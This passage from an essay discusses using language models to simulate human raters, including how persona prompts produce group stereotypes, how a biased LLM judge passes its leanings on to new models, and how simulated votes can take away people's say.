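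Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped nearly all the base models. It made little difference on average for models with post-training, because it moved them towards white raters and men but away from women and from Black and Asian raters. The harm was greatest for offensiveness. Black raters found the texts more offensive than the average rater did, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction to answer as a Black rater raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the average by only 0.003, yet the instruction to answer as a woman raised the models' ratings by 0.039.

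The models already rated the texts as more offensive than people did, so raising their ratings made the match worse. They had rated emails as less polite than people did, so raising those ratings improved the match, even for groups whose real ratings were below average. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the instruction produces a stereotype of the group rather than its judgments. Each text had only about six ratings on average, so the figures for one group on one text come from very few people. The researchers checked their group comparisons with two methods meant to account for this, and the main pattern held, though some gaps shrank.

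A developer who relies on such a judge will pass its leanings on to the new model, and naming a neglected group in the prompt may make the problem worse. It would be safer to have people from each group rate a random sample of the replies, then compare the judge with each group's ratings separately. The same reasoning applies to the city's 200 interviews.

### People's own say

Simulation may also take away people's say in decisions that affect them. In *The illusion of artificial inclusion* (2024), Agnew and co-authors reviewed proposals to replace human participants with models and argued that the proposals conflict with the values behind involving people, such as representation and inclusion. In their main argument, Anthis and co-authors discuss how accurate simulations could become and set aside whether anyone should build them.

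Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not answer the objection. Suppose the board of Oak Court, the co-operative that decides by simple majority, cancels the vote on guest parking because a model has forecast the result, and the forecast of 110 to 90 is exactly right. The members get the same parking charge as a vote would have produced, but they lose the power to bind the board, which could have ignored a forecast it disliked.

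They can also no longer tell whether the forecast was right. The evidence for a model's accuracy comes from comparing its predictions with what people actually say, and it goes out of date as people and their circumstances change. A co-operative that stopped holding votes would soon have to trust the model without current evidence that it was accurate.

Accuracy also depends on which questions the model is asked. In the public constitution project, participants wrote most of the statements. Even if a model had perfectly predicted the votes on the researchers' own statements, its predictions would have revealed nothing about the ones participants wrote. A model could conceivably also predict what people would propose and how a meeting would change their minds, but its users would still decide when to run it and what to do with the result.

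The objection is stronger for some uses than for others. When a noodle company asks people which promotion they prefer, it uses their answers as evidence for its own decision, so an accurate simulation would deprive them of little. Human raters in post-training also have limited power, since the developer hires them and writes their instructions. The public would lose more if a simulation replaced it in a project meant to give it a voice.

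A surgeon must ask an awake patient for consent to an operation, even when certain that the patient would agree. If the patient is unconscious, doctors and relatives try to work out what the patient would have wanted, and a more accurate prediction is better. By the same reasoning, a simulation could properly stand in for a member of Oak Court who can't attend, or who has chosen to let a model vote for her and can withdraw that permission. Jarrett and colleagues' test for digital representatives, which checks whether the replacement leaves the expected payoffs unchanged, would measure how well the model stands in for the member, but not whether she had agreed to it.
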